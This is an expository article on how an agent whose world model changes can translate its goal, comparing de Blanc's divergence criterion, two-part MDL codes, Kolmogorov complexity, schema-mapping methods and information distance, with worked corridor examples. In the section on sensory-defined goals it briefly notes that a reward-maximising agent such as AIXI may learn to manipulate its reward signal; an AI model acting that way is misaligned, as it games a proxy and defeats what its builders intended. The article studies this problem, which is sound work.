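# Choosing maps between world models by description length: two-part codes and information distance

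## World models, bridges and description length

A world model is a set of possible states, with rules for how the states change and what an observer sees in each one. A decision-theoretic agent has a world model and a utility function, which assigns a number to every state, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. If the agent replaces its model with a better one that has different states, its utility function is not defined on the new states. Researchers in artificial intelligence call this an ontological crisis, after "ontology", the philosophical term for an account of what exists. One way to resolve it is to find a map from the new states to the old ones, called a bridge, and use it to apply the old utility function to the new states. Many bridges are usually possible, and one way to choose among them is to prefer the bridge that gives the whole translation the shortest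 description in bits.

### Why the goal goes undefined

The usual illustration is a machine that makes diamonds. In the essay *ontology identification*, the machine's programmers know about atoms but nothing smaller. Its model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, and its utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of the same type. When evidence for nuclear physics arrives, a person using common sense would reinterpret "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons", but the utility function has no rule for doing so. A universe of protons and neutrons contains no basic object of type 6, so the utility function gives every state of it the same score.

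If the machine can only consider universes made of classical atoms, the simplest hypothesis that fits the data is that a gigantic computer, itself built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's camera. The machine then tries to make diamonds in whatever universe might house that computer.

Even the commonsense rereading involves choices. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The old goal did not determine whether a diamond made of it counts, because the old model had no neutrons.

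One could avoid this problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which remain defined when its world model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. This approach is unsatisfying, as de Blanc argued in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

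His alternative is composition. Write O₀ for the set of old states, O₁ for the set of new states, and U for the utility function on O₀. A bridge φ takes each new state to an old one, and

U′(s) = U(φ(s))

is then a utility function on the new states. The arrow has to run from new to old, against the direction of the agent's progress, because U accepts only old states as input. If the bridge is probabilistic, and gives a new state s only a distribution φ(o|s) over old states o, the translated utility is an average: U′(s) = Σ φ(o|s) · U(o), summed over the old states.

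A more recent, related construction involves two parties instead of one agent at two times. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a human evaluator's ontology as a function that gives every course of events a vector of feature strengths, and the human's values as a weighted sum of those strengths. They prove that a substitute model can represent everything the human's feedback might express if a linear map carries its features to the human's features and agrees with the human's beliefs about what they observe. Their theorem depends on whether such a map exists, but the question here is which map to choose when there are several, since any map from O₁ to O₀ yields a translated utility function. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic maps from five new states to four old ones, and most of them are poor translations.

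### De Blanc's criterion

De Blanc works with finite state models whose states are hidden from the agent. At each time step the agent performs an action, the model moves to a next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the current state, and the agent receives a sensor reading with probabilities that depend on the new state. A model with n states therefore consists of an n × n matrix Tˣ of transition probabilities for each action x and one matrix A of sensor probabilities. Both models share the same actions and possible sensor readings, since those belong to the agent's body.

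He sets three requirements for a bridge. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling states changes nothing. If the models are isomorphic (the same up to relabelling), the bridge should be an isomorphism. If they are nearly isomorphic, the bridge should nearly be one. He relies mainly on the third requirement, reasoning that two models of the same reality should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

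To measure "nearly", de Blanc adds a second stochastic map, from old states to new ones. He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. Each model can now simulate the other. To predict with the old model what an action does in the new one, translate the new state into old states with φ, apply the old model's rule for the action, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The prediction will usually be a little off, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence says how far:

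D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log₂ (P(i)/Q(i))

where P is the true distribution and Q the approximation. It is zero when the two agree and infinite when Q gives no probability to something that can happen. De Blanc picks the pair φ, φ⁻¹ that minimises the total

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where each D adds up the divergences of the matrix's columns, one column per state. The first two terms test how well the old model predicts the new one's transitions and readings, and the last two test the reverse. (The sensor terms follow his prose. His printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in those places, products whose dimensions do not match.)

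His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor has three readings: left end, right end and neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The actions and readings work as before, except that the sensor now reads "neither" in three cells instead of two.

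De Blanc searched for the best pair of maps by hill-climbing, that is, by starting from random values and keeping small changes that lowered the total. The program found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave this bridge, in which each column shows where one new cell goes:

| | new 1 | new 2 | new 3 | new 4 | new 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
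| old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map from the new cells to the old ones sends end cells to end cells and their neighbours to the corresponding neighbours, and it splits the middle cell almost evenly between the two old interior cells. The return map sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.270. It sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability 0.283.

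One entry in the total is the penalty for predicting a step right from new cell 3, which always leads to new cell 4. In the old model, new cell 3 corresponds to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 otherwise. The step then leads to old cell 3 or old cell 4, respectively. Only old cell 3 can translate back to new cell 4, and it does so with probability 0.715. The predicted probability of the correct outcome is therefore 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36, and the penalty is −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5.

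Composing the bridge with the goal gives a utility of 1 at the right end of the new corridor and 0 everywhere else. De Blanc had said beforehand that this was the most plausible answer. He thought one other answer, standing one step short of the right end, was just about defensible because the corridor turned out longer than expected.

The result is sensible, but this goal is an easy test because the sensor detects the right end in both models. A bridge that mapped new cell 5 entirely to any old cell except the fourth would predict the wrong reading with certainty and incur an infinite penalty, as would a bridge that mapped new cell 4 entirely to old cell 4. The split column doesn't affect the result, since both old interior cells have utility 0. If the goal had been to stand in the third cell of the old corridor, the translated utility would have been 1 at new cell 4 and 0.496 at the middle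 cell, and it is much less obvious that anyone should want those values.

De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly restores it. This holds well from old to new and back, where each interior cell returns to itself with probability about 0.85. It is an overstatement in the other direction, where the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself with probability 0.276, less often than it lands on either neighbour.

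He presents the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models and intractable for large ones. It also has no penalty for complicated maps, because every term in the total penalizes only wrong predictions. Even in the corridor, the two maps have 31 free numbers between them, fifteen in φ and sixteen in its partner, and the search may set each of them to any precision without penalty. With large models, the winning bridge could be an enormous table of finely tuned probabilities, and neither its size nor its precision would worsen its score. Penalizing complicated maps requires a measure of how long a map is.

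### Codes and bits

A code gives each item in a set its own string of 0s and 1s, called a code word. The item's code length in bits is the number of digits in its code word. Messages run several code words together, so the reader must be able to tell where one stops and the next begins. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the three-letter code a = 0, b = 10, c = 11, which can be read from left to right without commas. If c were 01 instead, the string 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca". The original code avoids this ambiguity because no code word is the beginning of another. Such codes are called prefix codes.

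Short code words are a scarce resource, and the Kraft inequality says how scarce. A prefix code with lengths L(x) exists exactly when

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves the inequality by assigning each code word the part of the interval from 0 to 1 whose binary expansions begin with that word. For example, 0 gets the left half, 10 the third quarter and 11 the last quarter. A word of length L gets a subinterval of length 2^(−L). Because no code word is a prefix of another, the subintervals don't overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given word lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can cut subintervals of the corresponding sizes off the interval, longest first, and read off the code words.

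Probabilities also add up to 1, so they can be converted into code lengths. If L(x) = −log₂ p(x), then 2^(−L(x)) = p(x), and these terms sum to 1, so the lengths are allowed. An event of probability 1/2 gets a one-bit codeword, and an event of probability 1/8 gets a three-bit codeword. Conversely, any prefix code assigns its items the weights 2^(−L(x)), which behave like probabilities. Codes and probabilities are therefore interchangeable up to rounding to whole bits, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) sets out. Rounding adds at most one bit to a whole message, so Grünwald ignores it and allows fractional lengths.

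If readings follow distribution P, the code with lengths −log₂ P has the shortest expected length. A code built for another distribution Q uses, on average, D(P‖Q) more bits per reading.

De Blanc's criterion adds up the bits that each model would waste if it encoded transitions and readings with predictions borrowed from the other. With his printed matrices, the total is about 9.9 bits. If the middle cell instead maps entirely to old cell 2, with the best possible return map for that choice, the total rises to about 10.5 bits. Mapping it to old cell 3 gives the same total by symmetry. The even split, which could also be read as a tie between those two maps, therefore saves a little over half a bit of misprediction. The criterion counts this saving but not the bits needed to write down the split. Writing the number 0.503 to three decimal places takes about ten bits, since there are about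 a thousand such numbers. A code that favours round fractions would write "one half" in far fewer bits, though still more than zero.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts both. Its premise is that any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so learning and compression are the same activity. Grünwald's example uses three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the chance of compressing it by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The third has about four 0s for every 1, and a code designed for that proportion needs about 0.72 bits per digit, or about 7,200 bits.

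In its simplest form, the minimum description length principle selects the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data D given H. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to record, while a polynomial that passes through every data point leaves no errors but takes many bits to state. The minimum usually falls somewhere between the two. When an agent changes models, the bridge replaces the hypothesis and the new model replaces the data.

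One must choose the code before seeing what it will describe, because afterwards one can always design a code that gives the favoured item the code word 1. The natural choice for L(D|H) is −log₂ of the probability that the hypothesis gives the data. L(H) has no natural choice, and Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and a very short one in another, which threatens to make the procedure arbitrary. Rissanen later avoided this problem by using one-part codes, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) recounts how the theory has since grown well beyond two-part codes. An agent that needs a bridge cannot easily do the same, because it needs a particular hypothesis, and a one-part code gives a total length for the data without singling one out.

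### The shortest program

The most ambitious answer to the question of which code to use is a programming language. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and require that no valid program be the beginning of another, so that programs form a prefix code. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts:

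K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

Any finite object that we can write as a string, including a world model, has a complexity in this sense. A run of 10,000 ones has a very low complexity, because the program needs only the number 10,000 and an instruction to print that many ones. Most strings have a complexity about equal to their length.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input free of charge:

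K(x|y) = min { length(p) : U(y, p) = x }.

*Normalized Information Distance* (Vitányi, Balbach and colleagues, 2008) defines the unconditional version as the special case in which y is the empty string. If y already contains x, the program only has to copy it. If y is the four-cell corridor and x the five-cell one, the program can reuse the rules for moving and sensing and add a cell, which is much shorter than describing the new corridor from scratch. K(x|y) is therefore a natural candidate for measuring how much of a new model the old one does not supply.

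Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, whatever x is. This constant can be large, so the choice of language can matter more for short strings than for long ones. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, conclude that the theory is asymptotic by nature and that stating the exact complexity of a particular string does not mean very much.

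A worse difficulty is that no program computes K. If one did, a second program could take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first whose complexity is at least m. This second program has a fixed length c, and supplying m takes at most about 2 log₂ m bits. The printed string would then have complexity at least m but also a description of at most 2 log₂ m + c bits, which is impossible once m is large. The argument formalizes the old paradox about the least number that nobody can describe in under twenty words. The conditional form is not computable in general either, since an algorithm for K(x|y) would give K(x) when y is empty. Kolmogorov remarked on this in 1965, without proof.

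Kolmogorov complexity can be approximated only from above. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a procedure that runs every program up to a suitable length for t steps, takes the length of the shortest one that has printed x as the estimate, and repeats with a larger t. The estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches the true value. But no general test can determine when it has done so, because a shorter program that is still running may yet halt with x as its output. For any t, the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings.

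When we choose a bridge by length, any description we find therefore gives a valid upper bound, but in general we cannot prove that no shorter one exists. Practical MDL avoids this problem by replacing the general-purpose language with a more limited code in which we can always compute the shortest description. Such a code misses some regularities, but for two corridors with nine cells between them, it lets us write down every candidate bridge and count.

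## The two-part code: bits for the map plus bits for what it leaves unexplained

Write f for a candidate bridge. It plays the same role as de Blanc's φ, except that f sends each new state to exactly one old state, without probabilities. The two-part criterion chooses the f that minimises

L(f) + L(new model | old model, f).

The second term is the residual, the number of bits needed to write down the new model given the old model and the bridge. The old model adds no bits because the agent already has it. The formula scores a bridge by how well it relates the two models and does not include the utility function. The agent then composes the best-scoring bridge with its old goal, whatever that goal is.

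Both lengths are in bits, so we don't need a separate rule for trading accuracy against simplicity. A map that takes ten more bits to state is better if and only if it shortens the residual by more than ten bits.

### What the message contains

To make sure the count leaves nothing out, imagine a sender who knows both models and a receiver who knows only the old one. They have agreed on a code in advance, and they both know how many states, actions and sensor readings the new model has. (Sending those numbers would cost the same under every bridge, so it would not affect the comparison.)

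The sender transmits the bridge first, and the receiver uses it to make a prediction for every entry in the new model's tables. For a new state s and an action x, the receiver looks up f(s), finds the old state o that x leads to from there, and collects all the new states that f sends to o. The next state should be one of these. In the sensor table, the reading in s should be the old model's reading in f(s).

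Some predictions will be wrong, and others will be right but leave several candidates. To correct the wrong ones, the sender transmits the number of wrong entries in each table, then their positions, then the right value for each, chosen from the options the receiver did not predict. Where a correct prediction leaves k candidates, the sender uses another log₂ k bits to pick out the right one. The receiver now has an exact copy of the new model, as well as the bridge, which is the part the agent wanted.

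A deterministic prediction gives every other outcome probability zero, and an outcome with probability zero has no finite code word. In his example of fitting a curve to points, Grünwald solves this problem by adding normally distributed noise to the curve, so that small errors take fewer bits to encode than large ones. A list of exceptions solves the same problem for tables of discrete states, but it doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

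A short fixed program could carry out the receiver's part. The conditional complexity K(new model | old model) is therefore at most the length of the whole message plus the length of that program.

### The corridor with cells 2 and 3 merged

Four maps from the five-cell corridor to the four-cell one keep the cells in order and use every old cell. Each of them merges one pair of neighbours, so M12, M23, M34 and M45 are convenient names. M23 sends new cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to old cells 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Applying the procedure to de Blanc's tables gives these predictions for the ten transitions:

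| New cell | Old cell | Step left: predicted | Actual | Step right: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | **3** |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | **2** | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The two entries in bold, the steps between the merged cells, are exceptions. A step right from new cell 2 ends in new cell 3, but both correspond to old cell 2, and in the old model a step from an interior cell always leads to a different cell. Two other predictions are right but leave open a choice between new cells 2 and 3, so each needs one bit to settle it. The sensor table has no exceptions, since both merged cells give the reading "neither", as old cell 2 does.

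| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which of the four maps | 2 |
| Number of wrong transitions, from 0 to 10 | log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 |
| Which two of the ten are wrong | log₂ 45 ≈ 5.49 |
| The right cell for each, out of four not predicted | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Choosing between new cells 2 and 3, twice | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Number of wrong sensor readings, from 0 to 5 | log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 |
| Total | ≈ 19.5 |

The exceptions and the two choices take 11.49 bits, and the two counts take about 6.04 bits. In this code, the counts take the same number of bits for every bridge, so they matter only when we compare using the old model with ignoring it.

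Without the old model, each of the ten transitions could lead to any of the five cells, and each cell could give any of three readings, so writing out the tables takes 10 log₂ 5 + 5 log₂ 3 ≈ 31.1 bits. The old corridor and M23 together save about 11.6 of those bits, or more than a third.

M34 is the mirror image of M23 and has the same length, so the criterion ranks them equally. The tie doesn't matter to an agent that wants to stand at the right end, because both maps send only new cell 5 to old cell 4. It would matter to an agent that wanted to stand in old cell 3, because M23 sends only new cell 4 there, while M34 sends both new cells 3 and 4.

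M12 and M45 each total about 19.7 bits, only 0.15 bits more than the best map. With M12, the old model's left wall accounts for the step from new cell 2 to new cell 1, because a step left from old cell 1 ends in old cell 1. That leaves one wrong transition instead of two, but M12 also wrongly gives new cell 2 the reading "left end". Under M45, the agent would be content to stand one step short of the right end, and a slightly different code could easily reverse the small margin that rules this out.

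### No bridge at all, or a bridge that is a lookup table

The sender could leave out the bridge and put everything in the residual. In the corridor this takes the full 31.1 bits and leaves the agent with a new model but no translation of its goal. This is still better than using a bad bridge. Suppose f sends every new cell to old cell 2. In the old corridor, steps from cell 2 lead to cells 1 and 3, and no new cell maps to either of those, so the receiver predicts none of the ten transitions correctly. Two of the five sensor readings are also wrong. The residual is about 34.6 bits, not counting the map. A sensible code therefore begins with one bit that indicates whether the old model is in use, which makes the totals 20.5 bits for M23 and 32.1 bits for starting afresh.

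The bridge at the other end lists an old state for every new one. In the corridor, this list takes five entries of two bits each. The total for M23 rises from 19.5 to 27.5 bits because the code can now name 1,020 other maps, nearly all of them useless. Larger models need much longer lists. Mapping a million new states to a thousand old ones this way takes about ten million bits. The rule "a nucleus with k protons is an atom of type k" replaces such a list with one line, and it covers nuclei that nobody has yet observed.

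A lookup table can give each state whatever counterpart produces the fewest exceptions. Under the two-part criterion, these special assignments are justified only where they shorten the residual by more bits than they take to state.

The first part of the message must be a map between states. If it could be any program, one permissible "bridge" would ignore the old model and print the new one. The residual would be empty and the total would be about the same as with no bridge, so we could not tell from the number of bits alone that anything had gone wrong.

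The choice of two bits for each of the four maps also needs a reason, since Grünwald's warning about arbitrary codes for hypotheses applies to bridges too. He recounts that the first MDL papers chose the code whose longest total message was as short as possible. Equal lengths follow the same idea on a small scale, because by the Kraft inequality any code that gives one of the four maps fewer than two bits must give another more than two. This worst-case argument does not justify limiting the list to four maps. That limit came from deciding that every bridge should respect order along the corridor, and it saved eight bits.

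### Describing tables and describing a stream

So far, the residual has described the new model itself, with each table entry appearing once. This behaves differently from the usual case in statistics, where the second part of a two-part code describes data, and there can always be more data.

Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor decides each step by tossing a coin, and the sender reports which cell it reaches. The receiver knows the actions and the starting cell. In the long run the agent spends equal time in all five cells, so the old model with M23 predicts the wrong cell in one step out of five. Without corrections to the tables, each step takes about 1.32 bits: 0.72 to indicate whether the prediction failed, an average of 0.4 to correct failures, and 0.2 to choose between candidates. The sender can instead correct the tables once, using 17.5 bits, after which the receiver can predict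 every step without further information. From the fourteenth step on, the second method uses fewer bits in total.

M23 itself takes two bits in either case, however long the agent walks. In general, as a stream gets longer, the data term grows roughly in proportion and the map term stays fixed. If one bridge is ten bits longer than another but saves 0.05 bits per observation, its total is higher at first, equal after 200 observations, and 490 bits lower after 10,000. On a long enough stream, the penalty for complicated maps therefore hardly matters, and the criterion again measures almost nothing but fit. Describing finite tables avoids this because the residual has a fixed size.

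The two versions also give different weight to different states. A stream counts a state in proportion to how often the agent visits it, so a bridge could badly misplace a state that comes up once in a million steps with almost no increase in description length. This is a serious weakness if the agent's goal concerns some rare event, such as an accident it is supposed to prevent. A table counts each entry once, however rare, so many states that the agent will never visit can outweigh the few in which it spends its time. An agent can use tables if it already has a complete new model, but if it has only a record of observations, it has to use the stream, at least until it has settled on a model.

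### Mappings between databases

Database researchers developed almost the same criterion to solve a practical problem. When two organisations store overlapping information in differently structured tables, they need a schema mapping, a set of logical rules stating which rows in the target database follow from which rows in the source. Gottlob and Senellart (2010), in *Schema mapping discovery from data instances*, proposed deriving these rules from one example of each database. They look for the mapping that needs the smallest repair to describe the target perfectly, given the source. The mapping corresponds to the bridge and the repair to the residual.

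*A Collective, Probabilistic Approach to Schema Mapping* (Kimmig, Memory and colleagues, 2017) summarises the quantity to be minimised as having three parts: the size of the mapping, the repairs for target rows that the mapping fails to produce, and the repairs for rows that it produces wrongly. The last two are different kinds of failure. A target database may list the Bank of Montreal when the source has no record of it, and that row may be correct even though no mapping could have produced it. The new model in an ontological crisis also has content that no mapping could produce, such as the neutrons in a carbon nucleus, so a criterion that rejected every bridge between the old and new models that left something over would never accept one.

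Kimmig and colleagues keep the three-part structure but count the faulty rows instead of repairing the rules. In their example, the source database lists a manager and a lead for each project, and the target lists a supervisor. The column names don't show whether the supervisor is the manager or the lead. Alice manages the BigData project, Bob leads it, and the target lists Alice as the supervisor. A rule that copies the lead therefore produces a row for Bob that isn't in the target and misses the row for Alice.

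In their appendix, they show how the result depends on the amount of data. They leave out the manager rule and consider whether to adopt a rule that copies the name of each project's lead along with the lead's employer. The rule contains four atomic statements, so its size is 4. On a target of four rows, it explains two, leaves two unexplained and produces two false ones, so its total is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. The empty mapping has size 0 and leaves all four rows unexplained, so it wins with a total of 4. Each further project that Alice leads adds a target row that the rule explains and the empty mapping does not. After four such projects the totals are equal, and after five the empty mapping's total is 9 while the rule's is still 8. They regard the empty mapping's win on the smaller data as a guard against overfitting. An agent in the same position would have no translation of its goal until it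 had more evidence.

These totals add atomic statements to rows and give every item a weight of one, so they are not description lengths. In an actual code, the number of bits for a row would depend on how many values could appear in it, and the number for a statement would depend on how many tables and variables it could mention. With three bits per row and two per statement, the same rule would total 20 bits against 12 for the empty mapping, and it would take only three more projects for the rule to have the shorter total. Counting bits removes the need to choose these weights by hand, but the weights then depend on how the code is designed.

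Gottlob and Senellart show that their criterion gives intuitive results when one database is derived from the other by basic operations. Kimmig and colleagues tested their version on hundreds of generated scenarios with known answers. It was more than 33% more accurate than a baseline that used only information about the schemas, and it routinely found the perfect mapping even when a quarter of the data was inconsistent. In a longer account, *A Collective, Probabilistic Approach to Schema Mapping Using Diverse Noisy Evidence* (2019), they report that the method still selects small, correct mappings when dozens of candidates could explain each row. These results are good evidence that scoring mappings by size plus errors can identify a correct one from a list. But the generator always included the correct mapping in the list, and an agent whose new model has just replaced atoms with something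 unfamiliar has no such guarantee.

Finding the minimum is hard. Gottlob and Senellart conclude that the decision problems related to their criterion have high complexity even in very restricted cases. Kimmig and colleagues prove that their own selection problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks whether n or fewer sets from a given collection can cover every element of a given set. Kimmig and colleagues turn each set in the collection into a rule of size 2 that produces target rows for the elements in that set. They also make 2n + 1 copies of each element's row, so that leaving out even one element adds more to the score being minimized than n rules do. A mapping with a total score of at most 2n then exists exactly when n or fewer sets cover everything. The difficulty comes from overlap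 in what the rules explain, and the proof still works if the three parts of the score have other positive whole-number weights.

Approximation helps to some extent. Qian's dissertation, *Discovering Information Integration Specifications From Data Examples*, describes a polynomial-time algorithm for a restricted class of mappings. It finds a mapping whose description length is at most about log n times the minimum, where n is the combined size of the example databases. Qian also proves that no such algorithm can improve on this ratio, and tried the method on a real mapping task. But a guarantee about description length is weak for someone who wants to translate a goal. In the corridor, M45's description length is only 1% greater than M23's, yet using M45 changes where the agent is willing to stand. A mapping several times longer than the minimum could have nothing in common with the best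 one.

Finding a mapping is easier when the algorithm can ask questions about it. *Active Learning of GAV Mappings* (ten Cate, Qian and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a working but opaque implementation of the mapping already exists and can be queried. Its algorithm finds a mapping of minimal size that closely approximates the unknown one, and it did significantly better than two earlier methods that work from examples. For a mapping between world models, the nearest equivalent to that implementation would be a person who could answer questions about what the old goal meant in new situations.

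### What an old model is worth in an analogy

In *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity*, Murena (2022) uses word puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to D" to study when a solved case helps with a new one. A model is a rule that generates a pair of word forms, such as "take a stem, then take the stem plus s", and a case is a pair such as film and films. Murena separates the description length into K(M) for the rule and K(case | M) for the case once the rule is known, and adds K(M_T | M_S) for the target's rule given the source's. Without the source, the shortest description of the new case has length K(M) + K(case | M), minimized over rules M. With the source, K(M | M_S) replaces K(M). The number of bits saved measures how reusable the source model is.

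Murena uses a very simple code for K(M_T | M_S). One bit indicates whether the target's rule is identical to the source's, and if it is not, the whole rule follows from scratch. If the source rule adds s, the code saves the rule's full length minus one bit on film and films. It saves nothing on mouse and mice, for which the shortest rule attaches "ouse" and "ice" to the letter m. It also fails in some cases where a person would see the connection at once. Indonesian forms some plurals by doubling, as in orang and orang-orang. If the source rule goes from the doubled form to the single one and the target rule goes the other way, the code cannot express "the same rule backwards", so the new rule must be written out in full. Murena notes that a code that allowed rules to be reversed would not have this problem.

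The reuse-or-redefine code would need 32.1 bits for the new corridor, because one corridor has five cells and the other has four, so the old model can't be reused unchanged. All of the saving from M23 comes from being able to reuse the old model with a list of corrections, instead of having to either copy it exactly or discard it.

Murena also distinguishes two senses in which a source model can be reusable, and the difference matters for an agent that changes its mind about the world. Suppose two rules describe a new case equally well. The first takes 30 bits from scratch but 0 bits given the source model. The second takes 20 bits with or without the source. The second rule is the better choice until the source is available, when the first becomes better and saves 20 bits. Murena calls the source weakly reusable here because it shortens the best description of the case. It is not strongly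 reusable, because it does not shorten the rule one would have chosen without it.

Strong reusability is the appropriate measure for an ontological crisis. It measures how much the old model helps to describe the particular new model that the agent has adopted because the evidence favoured it. For the corridor, the old model saves 10.6 bits, after subtracting the bit that indicates whether it is in use. Minimising the weaker quantity would let the agent choose its new model partly because it is easy to reach from the old one, so the agent's goal would translate more neatly but into a worse model of the world.

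The definitions require only that both models be computable, so they apply even when the source and target have nothing obvious in common. Murena points out that this moves the problem of comparing unlike things into the choice of reference machine. Murena also gives no code for probability distributions, or for one distribution given another. De Blanc's finite state models can need such a code, because their tables allow arbitrary probabilities. The corridor avoids this problem only because every entry in its tables is 0 or 1.

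## Information distance: translating in one direction or in both

The two-part code describes the new model to a receiver who has the old one, but a bridge maps new states to old ones, which is the opposite direction. To compare the two directions, we can write each model as a finite string and consider the shortest program that turns one string into the other. The length of that program is K(new | old) when it produces the new model from the old one, which is the number of bits the new model adds, and K(old | new) when it recovers the old model from the new one.

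The shortest program for translating in one direction can be much longer than the shortest program for translating back. Vitányi and colleagues compare a blank canvas with the *Mona Lisa*. A program that turns the canvas into the painting must contain a description of the whole painting, while a program that turns the painting into the canvas only has to erase it. Neither length alone is a distance in the ordinary sense, because a distance is the same in both directions.

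### From two lengths to one distance

The simplest way to get a symmetric measure is to add the two lengths, which gives the sum distance, K(x|y) + K(y|x). This overcounts when the two programs share information. Chater and Vitányi, in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, give a five-digit example with x = 01011 and y = 10001. The string z = 11010 has a 1 wherever x and y differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Flipping the digits of x where z has a 1 produces y, and flipping the same digits of y produces x. If x and y are long, random and unrelated strings of n digits, each direction needs about n bits and the sum distance is about 2n, but the n bits of z are enough for both directions.

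Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, therefore define the information distance as the length of the shortest program that works both ways:

E₀(x, y) = min { length(p) : U(x, p) = y and U(y, p) = x }.

The programs for the two directions can also overlap when one direction needs more bits than the other. Let u, v and w be unrelated random strings of 100 bits each, and let x be u and y be v followed by w. Translating x into y takes 200 bits, 100 to mark where u and v differ and 100 for w. Translating y into x takes only the 100 bits that mark the differences. The sum distance is 300 bits, but one program of about 200 bits can translate in both directions.

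The main theorem of Bennett and colleagues is that the shorter program's information always fits inside the longer one in this way. The information distance is thus approximately

max{K(x|y), K(y|x)},

which they call the max distance. The sum distance lies between one and two times this value.

### One program for both directions

Half of the theorem is immediate. A program that works in both directions also works in each, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program for the harder direction. The other half requires constructing a two-way program that is hardly any longer than that. *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance* (Bauwens, 2020) gives a short proof for plain complexity, C(x|y), which is defined like K(x|y) except that one program may be the beginning of another.

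For any number n, we can draw a graph whose points are all the finite binary strings, with a line joining x to y whenever C(x|y) and C(y|x) are both less than n. Fewer than 2ⁿ programs are shorter than n bits, and each turns x into at most one other string, so fewer than 2ⁿ lines meet at any point.

No algorithm can decide in general whether two given strings are joined, because C is not computable. But an algorithm can list the lines by running all the short programs on all the strings in parallel and adding a line whenever it has found a short enough program in each direction between two strings.

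We colour each line as it appears, using a colour that no line touching it already has. Fewer than 2ⁿ earlier lines touch it at one end and fewer than 2ⁿ at the other, so with 2ⁿ⁺¹ colours, one is always free. The 2ⁿ⁺¹ binary strings of n + 1 digits can serve as the colours.

The colour of the line between x and y is the two-way program. Given a colour p and either string, a fixed interpreter counts the digits of p to find n, then repeats the listing and colouring until a line of colour p appears at the given string. At most one such line appears there, so the interpreter outputs the string at its other end. The same procedure leads from that string back to the first, so the program does not need to specify which of the two is given.

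If the larger of C(x|y) and C(y|x) is m, x and y are joined when n = m + 1, and the colour has m + 2 digits. Running the interpreter on the reference machine adds a constant that does not depend on x or y.

The proof ignores computing time, and the interpreter might have to run for an extremely long time. The theorem is therefore compatible with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The colour also depends on the order in which the lines happened to appear, so knowing it does not tell an agent which new state corresponds to which old one.

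### How exact the equality is

For plain complexity, the information distance equals the larger one-way length up to a constant. Bennett and colleagues used prefix programs, for which their proof leaves a logarithmic error term. In the colouring argument, the interpreter gets n from where p ends. A prefix program has to mark its own end, for example by putting its length at the front. For a program of a million bits, that takes about 30 more bits in a standard code.

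Bennett and colleagues conjectured that the error could not be reduced to a constant. Mahmud later claimed to prove that it could, but *Information Distance Revisited* (Bauwens, 2019) showed that the claim is false. The 2020 paper sharpens this result: for every n, there are two strings of length n whose prefix information distance exceeds their max distance by at least a constant multiple of log log n. However, if two strings have the same length n and their max distance is at least 1.01 log n, the two distances are equal up to a constant. The exceptions are pairs that are very close together. Bauwens remarks that it is unusual for an equation to become more precise as the quantities in it grow.

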